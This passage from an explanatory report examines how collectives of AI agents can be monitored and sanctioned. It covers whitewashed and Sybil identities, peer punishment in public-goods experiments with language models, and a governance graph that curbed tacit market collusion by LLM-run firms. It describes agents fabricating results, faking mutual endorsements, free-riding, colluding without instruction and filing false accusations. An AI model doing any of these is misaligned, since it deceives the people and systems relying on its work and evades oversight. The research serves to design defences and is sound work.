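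Copying an agent also makes it harder to tell who broke a rule, because two copies of agent 47's files contain the same name and possibly the same key. Zhao and Zhao's procedure gives only one run at a time the authority to act as the agent, and cooperating systems reject the others. A malicious copy with working credentials can get around this unless the services it uses also check which run has that authority.

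Copies can also multiply an agent's rights. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each inherits the limit, together they can spend 200. In the paper's protocol, a central ledger divides the unspent budget among the successors. Revoking an agent's authority also stops any descendants that depend on it, and restoring an old version of an agent doesn't restore the budget it spent. Under these rules, an agent with ten hours of cluster time could give its two successors six and four hours, and suspending the agent would stop both. Two implementations of the protocol each made the intended decision in all 32 test cases, which confirms the logic. However, the guarantees hold only if every protected action passes through the system, and the prototype does not verify who is making a request.

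Whether a copy owes the original's penalties also depends on the rules. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated 16 service providers, 16 exact copies of their planning skills and eight customers. The market had 40 participants when the rules treated each copy as a new supplier, but 24 when they treated copies only as licensed capacity. A third set of rules treated copies as successors that shared some of the original's duties, and the market again had 40 participants. The technical record of the work was identical each time, so a log is not enough to establish who owes what. But every task succeeded, so the simulation never tested who would be liable for a failure.

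### Dropping a name or using many

An agent with a bad record can abandon its name and register again, a trick known as whitewashing. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model when this pays. A good reputation brings an agent more business, which it would lose by cheating, but it also means that customers entrust it with more that it can steal. In simplified notation, cheating pays better than honest work in the current period if

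$$(\theta - s)v - k > fv - asv - c$$

Here $v$ is the value of the business customers entrust to the agent. An agent that cheats can take a share $\theta$ of $v$, but it loses a deposit equal to a share $s$ of $v$ and pays $k$ to start again. An honest agent earns a fee $f$ per unit of business, pays $c$ to do the work well, and loses $a$ on each unit of deposit because it cannot use that money elsewhere.

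Suppose, for illustration, that $v = 100$, $\theta = 0.5$, $f = 0.1$, $k = 10$, $c = 5$ and $a = 0.05$. Without a deposit, cheating earns 40 and honest work earns 5. A deposit of 37 reduces the gain from cheating to 3, slightly less than the 3.15 that honest work then earns, but it cuts the honest agent's profit by more than a third. This comparison leaves out the future business that a cheat loses, so a smaller deposit may be enough if a reputation takes a long time to rebuild.

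An operator can also run many identities at once, which is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another, so that it looks like a popular and well-reviewed partner. In the library, five such identities could confirm each other's invented entries, and they would also give their operator extra votes.

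One defence is to count only recommendations traceable to someone the buyer already trusts. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rate sellers by following payments outward from a buyer's trusted partners. Payments between fake accounts don't raise their rating with that buyer until money reaches them from within the buyer's network. The researchers, who work at the payments company Circle, used records of 66 million payments by agents. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending. This made the ratings about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method based on similarity.

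| Remedy | Effect on a dropped name | Effect on many names | Cost to openness | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The cheat loses it | Each name needs its own | Shuts out agents with little money | Small |
| Entry fee or probation | A new name costs money or time | The cost rises with each name | Honest newcomers pay it too | Small |
| Trust through known partners | A new name has no links | Fakes cannot vouch for each other | Newcomers need an introduction | Dealings must be visible |
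| Verified operator | Penalties follow the operator | The operator's names count as one party | Shuts out anonymous operators | Somebody holds the operator's identity |

Deposits and entry fees also favour rich operators, who can afford many names. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes distrust of newcomers as an inherent social drawback of pseudonyms that are easy to obtain.

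Verifying operators suits the library, which has only eight, all companies or universities. It is harder in an open market. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier but, as Gatta and colleagues note, does not tie it to a verified person. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that the standard itself lists Sybil manipulation as a risk. Some designers want agents whose identities do not depend on any human operator, as *The Agent Economy* (2026) envisions, and this would rule out verifying operators as a remedy.

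Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. An intermediary could reduce these risks by disclosing only that two agents have the same operator, without naming it. Others could then discount the agents' praise for each other, though an operator could still conceal the connection by using several companies.

### Agents as monitors

Tracing an entry to its operator is useful only if somebody notices that the entry is false. *SYLVA* (2026), a design for a market of agents, relies on random checks of 5% to 10% of the work. When a customer rejects a result, three other agents also repeat the task, and an agent at fault loses part of its deposit. If the library re-ran 10% of entries at random, the chance of checking at least one of an agent's false entries would pass 50% only once it had filed seven. At 5%, the number rises to fourteen.

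Checks use up cluster time and also disadvantage the monitors. An agent that spends its week on re-runs files fewer entries and earns less cluster time, so it has a reason to check carelessly unless the library rewards the work.

Other agents can see things that developers cannot. If one agent sends another harmful code, the sender's developer may never learn of it, but the recipient can report it. When an agent runs on its operator's own computer, the agents it deals with may be the only witnesses. Chan and colleagues therefore propose incident reporting systems that help agents collect evidence and file reports, filter out worthless reports, and analyse and respond to the rest.

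But these witnesses can rarely tell why an agent did what it did. The monitor can detect that its figure differs from agent 47's, but not whether agent 47 invented the number, mixed up two units or used another version of the software. The full log might settle this, but agent 47's operator may refuse to show it to a competitor's agent.

Honest monitors can accuse many innocent agents. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 entries are false, and that a re-run fails to reproduce 95% of false entries and 5% of honest ones. Re-running all 1,000 would flag 19 false entries and 49 honest ones, so 72% of the accusations would be wrong. If a second monitor repeated the flagged runs and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 18 false entries and two or three honest ones would still be flagged. However, two copies of the same model with the same software may make the same mistake, so the second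 monitor should differ from the first.

Other false reports are deliberate, for instance when a company's agents accuse a rival's agents to make them lose cluster time. Chan and colleagues also expect agents to become better at writing convincing reports, which attackers could use to flood a reporting system and distract from real incidents. Identity binding might help, because the library could then penalize operators whose agents repeatedly make baseless accusations. But an agent that expects a penalty for being wrong may keep quiet about a breach it cannot prove. Confidential reports, like those in aviation, would protect the agent from retaliation if the library knew who filed a report and the accused did not. However, the accused would then find it harder to show that the accuser had a motive to lie.

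## Punishment by other agents

Suppose the library has re-run agent 47's entry twice and concluded that agent 47 invented the result. Somebody still has to impose a penalty, and the simplest arrangement is to let the other agents do it. Any of them could give up an hour of its own cluster time to take three hours from agent 47, or stop exchanging notes with agent 47 and lose access to its notes. This is peer punishment, a sanction that one participant imposes on another by giving up something of its own. In the Google DeepMind study that Kumari reported, some of the 100 mathematics agents objected to the cheating but had no means to punish it. The study therefore cannot show whether they would have made such a sacrifice, or whether punishment would have stopped the cheating.

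Economists have put both questions to people for decades, mostly with a game whose payoffs anyone can work out by hand.

### The public goods game

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had people play the game in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. In each round every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever put it there. A player who contributes $c_i$ tokens therefore earns

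$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j$$

This is the linear public good game from the first section with $n = 4$, $\alpha = 1.6$ and $\beta = 1$, except that each player has 20 tokens instead of one unit. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so a player who cares only about their own earnings keeps everything. But each contributed token returns 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32. If nobody contributes, each earns 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free-rider earns 44, made up of the 20 tokens they kept and 24 from the pot, while the other three earn 24 each.

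In the version with punishment, the players then see what the others contributed and can assign punishment points. Each point costs the punisher one token and removes three from the target. The free-rider gained 12 tokens by not contributing. Four points cancel that gain, and a fifth leaves the free-rider with 29 tokens, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing.

A total of five points makes free-riding unprofitable, but the free-rider still ends up with more than the contributors. If the three contributors assign two points each, they end the round with 22 tokens each and the free-rider with 26. The free-rider falls behind only when they assign three points each, which leaves it with 17 and them with 21. This matters if agents imitate whoever earns most, because they would keep copying a free-rider that had lost its gain but still earned more than the contributors. Punishment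 also costs the group tokens. Each point removes one from the punisher and three from the target, so nine points remove 36 of the group's 116 tokens.

### Who pays for punishment

Suppose one contributor buys all five points and the free-rider contributes everything in the next round. The table shows total earnings over the two rounds.

| Response to the free-rider | The punisher | Each other contributor | The free-rider |
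|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes and the free-riding goes on | – | 48 | 88 |
| One contributor buys five points and the free-rider reforms | 51 | 56 | 61 |

Even a selfish player does better by punishing here, ending up with 51 rather than 48. But the contributors who don't punish end up with 56, so each of them would rather leave the job to somebody else. If they all wait, nobody punishes and the free-riding continues. This is second-order free-riding, which means benefiting from enforcement while leaving others to carry it out.

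The problem gets worse as the end of the game approaches. A free-rider punished in the last round has no chance to reform, so the player who spends the five tokens to punish gains nothing.

The problem also gets worse as the group grows. In a group of four, a reformed free-rider who contributes 20 tokens per round brings each of the others 8 tokens. In the library, with $n = 100$ and $\alpha = 2$, a unit of honest work brings each of the other agents only 0.02 units. If catching and punishing agent 47 takes half a unit of work, agent 47 must work honestly for 25 rounds before the punisher recovers that effort. The other 98 agents receive the same benefit without helping to punish.

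However, punishers lose something only when there is somebody to punish. In a group where nearly everyone complies, they lose almost nothing, so the readiness to punish can survive for a long time. It can also disappear without anyone noticing, because an agent that would never punish looks the same as one that would but hasn't needed to.

### What people do

In Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), many players punished free-riders, and contributions rose. The experiment reshuffled the groups after every round, so punishers could not gain if the person they punished later contributed more. A purely selfish player would therefore not have punished anyone. Without punishment, contributions in such games usually start near half the endowment and decline. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, draws on Fehr and Gächter and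 on Herrmann and colleagues to put people's final-round contributions at 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

That rise of 12.2 tokens in each player's contribution increases average earnings by only 7.3 tokens. Each punishment point destroys four tokens, so an average of two points per player would wipe out the gain. Groups therefore gain from punishment only if the threat of it soon makes most actual punishment unnecessary.

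Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner came to a similar conclusion in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Their participants drew on a shared resource and could talk, fine each other, or do both. Talking helped considerably, even though their agreements were not binding. Fines without talk helped much less, because participants spent a large part of the gains on fining each other. Groups that could talk and then chose their own sanctions did best. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, summarises this research programme's results as 37% efficiency without communication and 97–100% with repeated communication and self-imposed sanctions.

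People also move towards sanctions when they have the choice. In an experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006), players chose in each round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. At first they tended to prefer the group without sanctions. By the final rounds, 92.9% had chosen the group with them, according to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiment with language models. The human players contributed an average of 18.3 of 20 tokens and punished 1.66 times for every reward.

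All of this assumes that players punish low contributors. Herrmann and colleagues ran their game with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world and found that in some places players punished high contributors (antisocial punishment) as much as low ones. The chapter *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among the cities where a substantial share of participants did this, and Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among those where groups quickly learned to cooperate. In some places, antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit of punishment entirely. Weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law in a country predicted more antisocial punishment, though a correlation across 16 places cannot show that either causes it.

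Under these payoffs, a small amount of antisocial punishment can make free-riding pay. Before punishment, a free-rider earns 12 tokens more than a contributor, and each punishment point removes three tokens. If free-riders receive five points and contributors none, free-riders lose 15 tokens more to punishment, so contributing pays. If contributors receive two points each, the difference falls to nine tokens and free-riding pays. More generally, each extra token a player contributes costs it 0.6 tokens, so contributing pays only if each extra token reduces the punishment the player receives by more than 0.2 points.

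One explanation for antisocial punishment is that free-riders who have lost tokens take revenge on those they suspect of punishing them. The library's agents would have a second motive, because they compete for cluster time and the best contributor is also the strongest competitor. If the agents can penalize anyone, some may target the library's most productive members. The library could block the worst of this with a simple check that accepts penalties only against agents with a failed re-run.

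### Learning agents and pointless rules

Researchers studied punishment among artificial agents before they had language models to test. In *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues used agents that started with no knowledge of their world and learned by trial and error from rewards. The agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so it was hard for an agent to learn which berry had harmed it.

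In one condition the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it acquired a visible mark, and the others could punish marked agents. The agents then learned to avoid the poison better, because punishment came sooner than the illness. Köster and colleagues next added a taboo on a harmless berry. This rule protected nobody, yet the agents' overall returns rose further. With two taboos there were more violations to punish, so the agents got more practice at enforcement. Agents learned to comply once others had learned to enforce.

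The experiment doesn't test second-order free-riding, because the program rewarded agents for punishing a marked agent. It shows how enforcement can spread among agents that have a reason to enforce. Unlike these foragers, language-model agents have also been trained on a lot of text about rules and punishment, so they may need less practice. A trivial rule could still be useful in the library, because if serious breaches are rare, frequent small ones would show whether any agents are still prepared to punish.

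### Language models that choose their group

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language-model agents the choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people, between a group with sanctions and a group without. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on punishment removed three.

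If all seven join the sanctioning group and contribute everything, each finishes the round with 52 tokens, including the 20 it did not spend on sanctions. If nobody contributes, each finishes with 40. A lone free-rider finishes with about 15.4 tokens more than a contributor in a fully cooperative group, so one punishment token from each of the other six is enough to make free-riding unprofitable.

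The agents could see what everyone had done in the previous five rounds, but they could not talk to each other, and the program relabelled them every round. They could punish that round's lowest contributor but could not recognise a repeat offender. The prompts gave them no goal and did not suggest that cooperation was desirable.

In the table below, the first four rows are conventional models. The other five are reasoning models, which their developers trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Three of those five rows are o3-mini at different effort settings. The last column is calculated from the rules of the game. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to average earnings and rewards only move tokens between agents, so without punishment an agent would average 40 plus 0.6 times the mean contribution.

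| Model | Tokens contributed | Joined the sanctioning group (%) | Punishments per reward | Average payoff | Payoff without any punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98 | 0.05 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98 | 0.00 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59 | 0.50 | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100 | 0.06 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 | 0.60 | 39.8 | 43.2 |
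| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48 | 0.08 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43 | 0.22 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100 | 0.71 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70 | 0.88 | 37.0 | 47.5 |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. Llama-3.3-70B matched the human average. Agents running on o1-mini left the sanctioning group and drifted towards contributing nothing, while o3-mini at its low and medium settings kept contributing a middling amount whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and free-riding, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of each, compared with five for each of the others.

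The agents also enforced cooperation differently from people. All the models rewarded more than they punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Llama's agents contributed the most but earned less than GPT-4o's, because punishment cost about 4.4 tokens per agent per round. In the o3-mini run at high effort, punishment cost 10.6 tokens. Those agents mostly cooperated, but they finished with less than the 40 tokens they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

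Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasons the agents gave for their decisions. Agents in groups that grew more cooperative were 63 percentage points more likely to appeal to cooperation than agents in groups that collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups more often cited equilibrium strategies or the advantage of free-riding. One o1-mini agent explained that without sanctions, contributing nothing maximised its own payoff, which is correct if the game is played for only one round. The reasons a model states may not be what produced its choice.

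These results don't establish that reasoning makes agents selfish, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and something else in how OpenAI trained them may be responsible. However, the contrast between Llama and o1-mini persisted when the researchers varied the game's parameters and presented it as a story, and Teo cites a separate study by Li and Shirado (2025) in which reasoning models free-rode more. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have changed their training substantially since then.

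### Adding punishment to the same game

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues never ran their game without the sanctioning group, so they could not measure how much sanctions raised contributions. Teo compared groups with and without a punishment stage, using the game of Herrmann and colleagues and six Qwen 2.5 models. The models had from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Each group had four agents and played ten rounds. In the punishment stage, an agent could assign up to ten points to each of the others, giving up one token for every three removed from the target. Targets did not learn who had punished them.

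The table gives mean contributions in the last round. The final column shows how much more punishment an agent received, over all rounds, for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means the agents punished high contributors more.

| Players | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
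| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |

People gained about twelve tokens from the possibility of punishment, while the models lost between 0.25 and 2.32. Teo gives no margins of error for these differences, so the models' small declines may be noise, but no model in the table showed a gain like the human one.

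Three of the six models punished generous agents more than stingy ones. Revenge does not explain this, because at every model size there was almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt out in the next. The smallest and largest of the three also targeted high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo suggests that these models react to whichever number stands out. The 7-billion-parameter model does not fit this account, since it punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the game as a whole.

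The word "punishment" does not seem to be the problem either. When Teo called the points deductions, fees or just "points" without changing their effect, no label consistently produced higher contributions across the model sizes.

The result for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, is the most puzzling. Contributing an extra token increases an agent's earnings only if it reduces the agent's punishment by more than 0.2 points. If Teo's measure counts points, the reduction exceeded that threshold, so an agent could have earned slightly more by contributing more, yet the agents contributed slightly less. If the measure counts tokens removed, the threshold is 0.6, and the punishment was too weak to make contributing more worthwhile.

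Teo calls the paper a working draft and describes the pattern of targeting as a secondary observation that needs replication, because it changes with model size and wording. A program extracted the points from the agents' free-text answers and counted any answer it could not read as zero, so the agents may have punished more than the figures show. The Qwen 2.5 models date from 2024 and are small by 2026 standards, and none of the models tested was a reasoning model.

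### Reconciling the two experiments

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the high contributions that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observed need not have come from punishment. GPT-4o agents joined the sanctioning group almost every time and contributed 13.7 tokens on average, but hardly ever punished anyone. They may have contributed because of the rewards, because they feared punishment, or because the model tends to contribute anyway. Such a tendency is plausible, since even with no sanctions, Qwen agents contributed between 8 and 16 tokens in the last round.

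The same tendency leaves less room for punishment to raise contributions. People's contributions fall from round to round, to only 3 of 20 tokens, and punishment halts the decline. Contributions by Qwen's agents mostly stayed flat or rose, so there was no decline to halt. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because contributions by the 32-billion-parameter model finished at 8 tokens, 12 below the maximum.

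Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also let their agents reward each other, which the agents did far more than they punished, whereas Teo's agents could only punish. An agent that raises its contribution after a reward may respond badly to a deduction. Separating the two effects would require running the same models with rewards only, punishment only, both and neither.

Punishment can deter an agent only if the agent notices it, connects it with its own low contribution and contributes more next time. Teo's agents may have failed at any of these steps. When Teo told the 32-billion model what the others would contribute on average, it matched them about as closely as people do, but across the rounds of a game it kept its contribution at the same level. The sample history that Teo prints shows an agent the contributions and its own earnings, with no separate line for deductions. If the agents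 in the punishment condition saw the same kind of history, they had to infer from their earnings that somebody had punished them. If penalties are meant to work on agents, a library should state the penalty and the reason for it in the agent's own record.

Players in both experiments see exactly what everyone contributed, whereas an agent in the library sees only an entry that may be true or false. In the example from the previous section, re-running 1,000 entries produced 49 false accusations and 19 correct ones. Even well-meaning agents that punished on that evidence would mostly punish contributors whose entries were true. This would have the same effect on incentives as antisocial punishment, so peer punishment should wait until a second re-run has confirmed the first.

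### Agreements and shared resources

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner found that talk and sanctions work best together, but neither of the language-model experiments above allowed the agents to talk. Hugo Dante has repeated their 1992 experiment with language-model agents. Ruan and Zhang report that in Dante's 2025 paper the agents reached 100% efficiency when they had both agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only communicate. This would differ markedly from people, who did fairly well with talk alone. It is also hard to reconcile with the abstract of Dante's dissertation, *Behavior in Silico*, where Dante writes that the replication reproduces the central results of the original, since one of those results was the success of unenforced agreements. Ruan and Zhang's own experiments, meant to test rules that agents make for themselves in groups of 50 to 1,000, were still running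 when they published their proposal.

Another group has tested peer punishment in a game where the agents have to find out for themselves how their actions pay. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, argue that language models may cooperate in standard games because they remember the textbook answer. Their agents harvest a resource that regrows, see the results and some of their peers' results, and receive no formula for their earnings. In simplified notation, the change in an agent's wealth in each round is

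$$\Delta P_i = h_i - c - \gamma B_i - \beta V_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the agent's harvest and $c$ is the amount it must consume. $B_i$ is 1 if the agent punished another agent in that round, which reduces its wealth by $\gamma$, and $V_i$ is 1 if another agent punished it, which reduces its wealth by $\beta$. An agent whose wealth falls below zero starves and drops out. Punishing others can therefore cause a poor agent to starve, and where resources are scarce, the agents that punish may be the first to drop out.

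Gupta and colleagues first ran the game with ten scripted agents that imitated richer peers. Cooperation faded after they switched punishment off in round 15, as it does among people. This confirms that the simulation behaves as intended, but scripted agents cannot show what language models would do. In the version with language models, each agent reads a summary of what a few others did and then decides whom to punish. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and imitation can produce cooperation in societies built on different models, though the models differ systematically. Their formula deducts nothing for inspecting a peer, but in the library inspection is the part that uses the most resources, so second-order free-riding should be more severe there.

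There is little evidence from newer models. *MASTOC-LLM* tests whether three agents with herds of cows on a common pasture develop monitoring and graduated sanctions without being told to. In preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, the commons repeatedly collapsed. These are small models, and preliminary runs are weak evidence of why they failed, but the result doesn't support the hope that agents will build Ostrom's institutions unprompted. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers, elections and adjustable visibility of punishment to the public goods game, making it a study of how agents compete for power within a group. Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso of 25 models in 38 games, in which cooperation varied 48-fold between models and collapsed in the last round of games with a known end. If models differ that much, a collective can't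 assume that a sanction that works on one operator's agents will work on another's.

Groups in which every agent runs on the same model also do not face the hardest case, a newcomer that does not share the others' habits. *Restitution Over Deterrence* tested such a newcomer in a simulated fishery. A single greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents. The researchers then let the agents decide by majority vote to return the offender's catch to the lake at once, which improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families.

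Returning the catch avoids several problems with peer punishment. It destroys nothing, whereas each punishment point in the public goods game destroys four tokens. No single agent has to give up its own resources to act. It also protects the lake even if the offender never learns from it, which matters if agents respond to deductions as weakly as Teo's did. The library's equivalent would be to delete a false entry and take back the cluster time it earned. Restitution alone is a weak deterrent, though, because an agent that loses only what it took, and only when caught, still profits from cheating on average. The library would therefore need a further penalty for breaches that often go unnoticed. A majority could also vote to confiscate an honest competitor's catch. The vote worked in the fishery because the program carried it out immediately, but in the library somebody would need the power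 to delete agent 47's entry and reduce its cluster time against its operator's wishes.

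## Sanctions imposed by a common authority

If the library's members give one body the power to impose penalties, no single agent has to give up its own cluster time to punish agent 47. The members all contribute, for instance by reserving 5% of the cluster for enforcement before they divide up the rest, so an agent saves no time by waiting for others to act. A common authority can also refuse to penalize an agent whose rivals merely want it out of the way. But its mistakes affect every member, and whoever controls it can decide who uses the cluster.

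Pierucci and colleagues propose a governance graph to fix in advance what such an authority can do. The designer treats the agents as black boxes and tries to set rewards and penalties so that an agent pursuing its own payoff does best by complying. The designer does not assume that training has given the agents good values, or that an agent that passes a safety test will behave the same way once deployed.

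### From a rule to a sanction

The graph consists of states, such as "active" and "suspended", and arrows that show which moves between states the rules permit. In the library, a case against agent 47 would go through these steps:

1. Before the agents start work, the designers publish a manifest. This is a machine-readable file that lists every state, every arrow, the size of each penalty and the rules on timing. Nobody can change it while the system is running.
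2. A detector observes public records, in this case the results of re-runs.
3. If the evidence crosses a threshold in the manifest, such as two failed re-runs of the same entry, the detector opens a case that names the rule and the evidence.
4. A program in the manifest selects an arrow, for example from "active" to "warning".
5. A controller checks that the manifest contains this arrow, that agent 47 is in the state where the arrow starts and that any waiting period is over. Otherwise it blocks the move.
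6. The controller moves agent 47 to the new state and imposes whatever sanction the manifest attaches to the move.
7. Agent 47 can return to "active" by a route that the manifest also lists. A warning may lapse after a certain time, for instance, or a clean record may reduce a fine.
8. The controller records every move, including the ones it blocked, in a log that it can add to but not edit. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can tell which rules were in force.

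The rules follow an extended version of Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, in which the "or else" part of a rule specifies an arrow in the graph. The controller is responsible for carrying it out. The steps include no hearing at which agent 47 could dispute the evidence.

### A market that two firms can divide

Pierucci and colleagues tested a governance graph in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They reused a set-up from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which Lin and colleagues found that firms run by language models divided the market between themselves without being told to collude.

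Two firms sell two products, and each can make up to 100 units per round. Firm 1 makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while firm 2 has the opposite costs. If the firms together make $Q$ units of a product, its price in dollars is

$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

A language model runs each firm, with instructions to maximise the firm's long-run profit. It receives recent quantities, prices and profits and keeps notes from round to round, but it cannot communicate with the other firm.

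In the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, which the experiment uses as its benchmark for competition, each firm produces the amounts that earn it the most given what the other produces. Each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. The firms can reach this outcome without an agreement if each learns that its rival stays out of one product as long as it stays out of the other.

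Pierucci and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, each firm's prompt contained a ban on collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, with a warning that somebody might monitor its decisions. In the third, the firms operated under a governance graph.

The graph's detector was ordinary software with fixed thresholds. It looked for firms that specialised in one product, products dominated by one firm, sudden moves in the same direction, and quantities that stayed unusually alike. A first case led to a warning, which carried no fine. Fines then took 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Two clean rounds earned a firm a credit that it could use to lower its fine by one level. Each round, both firms read a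 notice that gave their status, the penalties and advice on how to recover.

### What the sanctions changed

The experiment sorted runs into tiers of collusion using two measures. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products, and concentration is how far one firm dominates a product. The tier depended on how much either measure exceeded the competitive benchmark. A run could also reach one of the top two tiers with somewhat lower values if both measures were high.

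Six pairs of firms each played 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. In three pairs, both firms ran on the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three pairs combined two of these models. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of runs in each tier.

| Tier | Excess specialisation | Excess concentration | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
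|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | Any | Any | 11.1 | 11.1 | 47.8 |
| 2, moderate | Over 25% | Over 15% | 17.8 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 3, strong | Over 75% | Over 50% | 21.1 | 24.4 | 18.9 |
| 4, severe | Over 150% | Over 80% | 50.0 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Mean tier | | | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The graph lowered the mean tier for all six pairs. If the graph had no effect, there would be about a 3% chance of all six moving in the same direction. The written ban had no reliable effect. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

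In X's simulated office, by contrast, a detailed prompt prevented every violation, possibly because X's rule forbade a single recognisable act, transferring a confidential file. A firm divides a market gradually, through quantities that look harmless in any one round. The ban given to the firm also conflicted with the rest of its prompt, which told it to look for the most profitable strategy.

The graph worked through actual penalties as well as threats. Over the 90 runs, the controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no enforcement. It also blocked 244 requests for suspension because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough. The firms used 24 of the 30 credits they earned.

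### What the experiment leaves open

A lower tier does not necessarily mean a better deal for buyers, because the tiers don't account for prices. The game's formula lets readers compare four outcomes in which both firms behave the same way.

| Units each firm makes (cheap product / other product) | Price ($) | Profit per firm ($) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 / 26.7, the competitive benchmark | 63.33 | 1,444 | 0, no evidence |
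| 60 / 0 | 70.00 | 1,800 | 4, severe |
| 80 / 5 | 57.50 | 1,438 | 4, severe |
| 30 / 30 | 70.00 | 1,500 | 0, no evidence |

The firms in Lin and colleagues' study often settled at around 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities buyers pay less than under competition and the firms gain nothing, yet the run counts as severe collusion. If both firms made 30 units of each product, buyers would pay as much as under full division, but the run would count as free of collusion. The detector's check for quantities that stay alike might catch the second case, but the tiers would not detect it.

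The experiment therefore shows that the graph broke up the division of the market, not that buyers paid less. The firms' average combined profit per run fell from $79,829 to $66,815, but Pierucci and colleagues attribute this to both weaker collusion and the fines.

The detector and the tiers also rely on the same two measures, so a firm that learned to satisfy the detector would automatically look less collusive. The notices included instructions to diversify across products as well as information about penalties. The written ban also mentioned specialisation but contained no feedback on a firm's own conduct. Running the market with the notices but without the fines would show how much of the improvement came from the sanctions.

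Pierucci and colleagues chose the penalties and credits through trial runs in this market, then fixed them and collected fresh runs for the comparison. The fresh runs guard against picking a lucky result, but the same settings may fail elsewhere. They did not test markets with more firms or markets where firms can talk to each other, and the three models they used were small, fast ones from 2025.

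The agents also did not govern themselves, since the designers wrote the manifest and software enforced it. The experiment therefore tested enforcement only at the lowest degree of self-government. It does not show whether agents could run such a system or amend it sensibly.

### How large a sanction has to be

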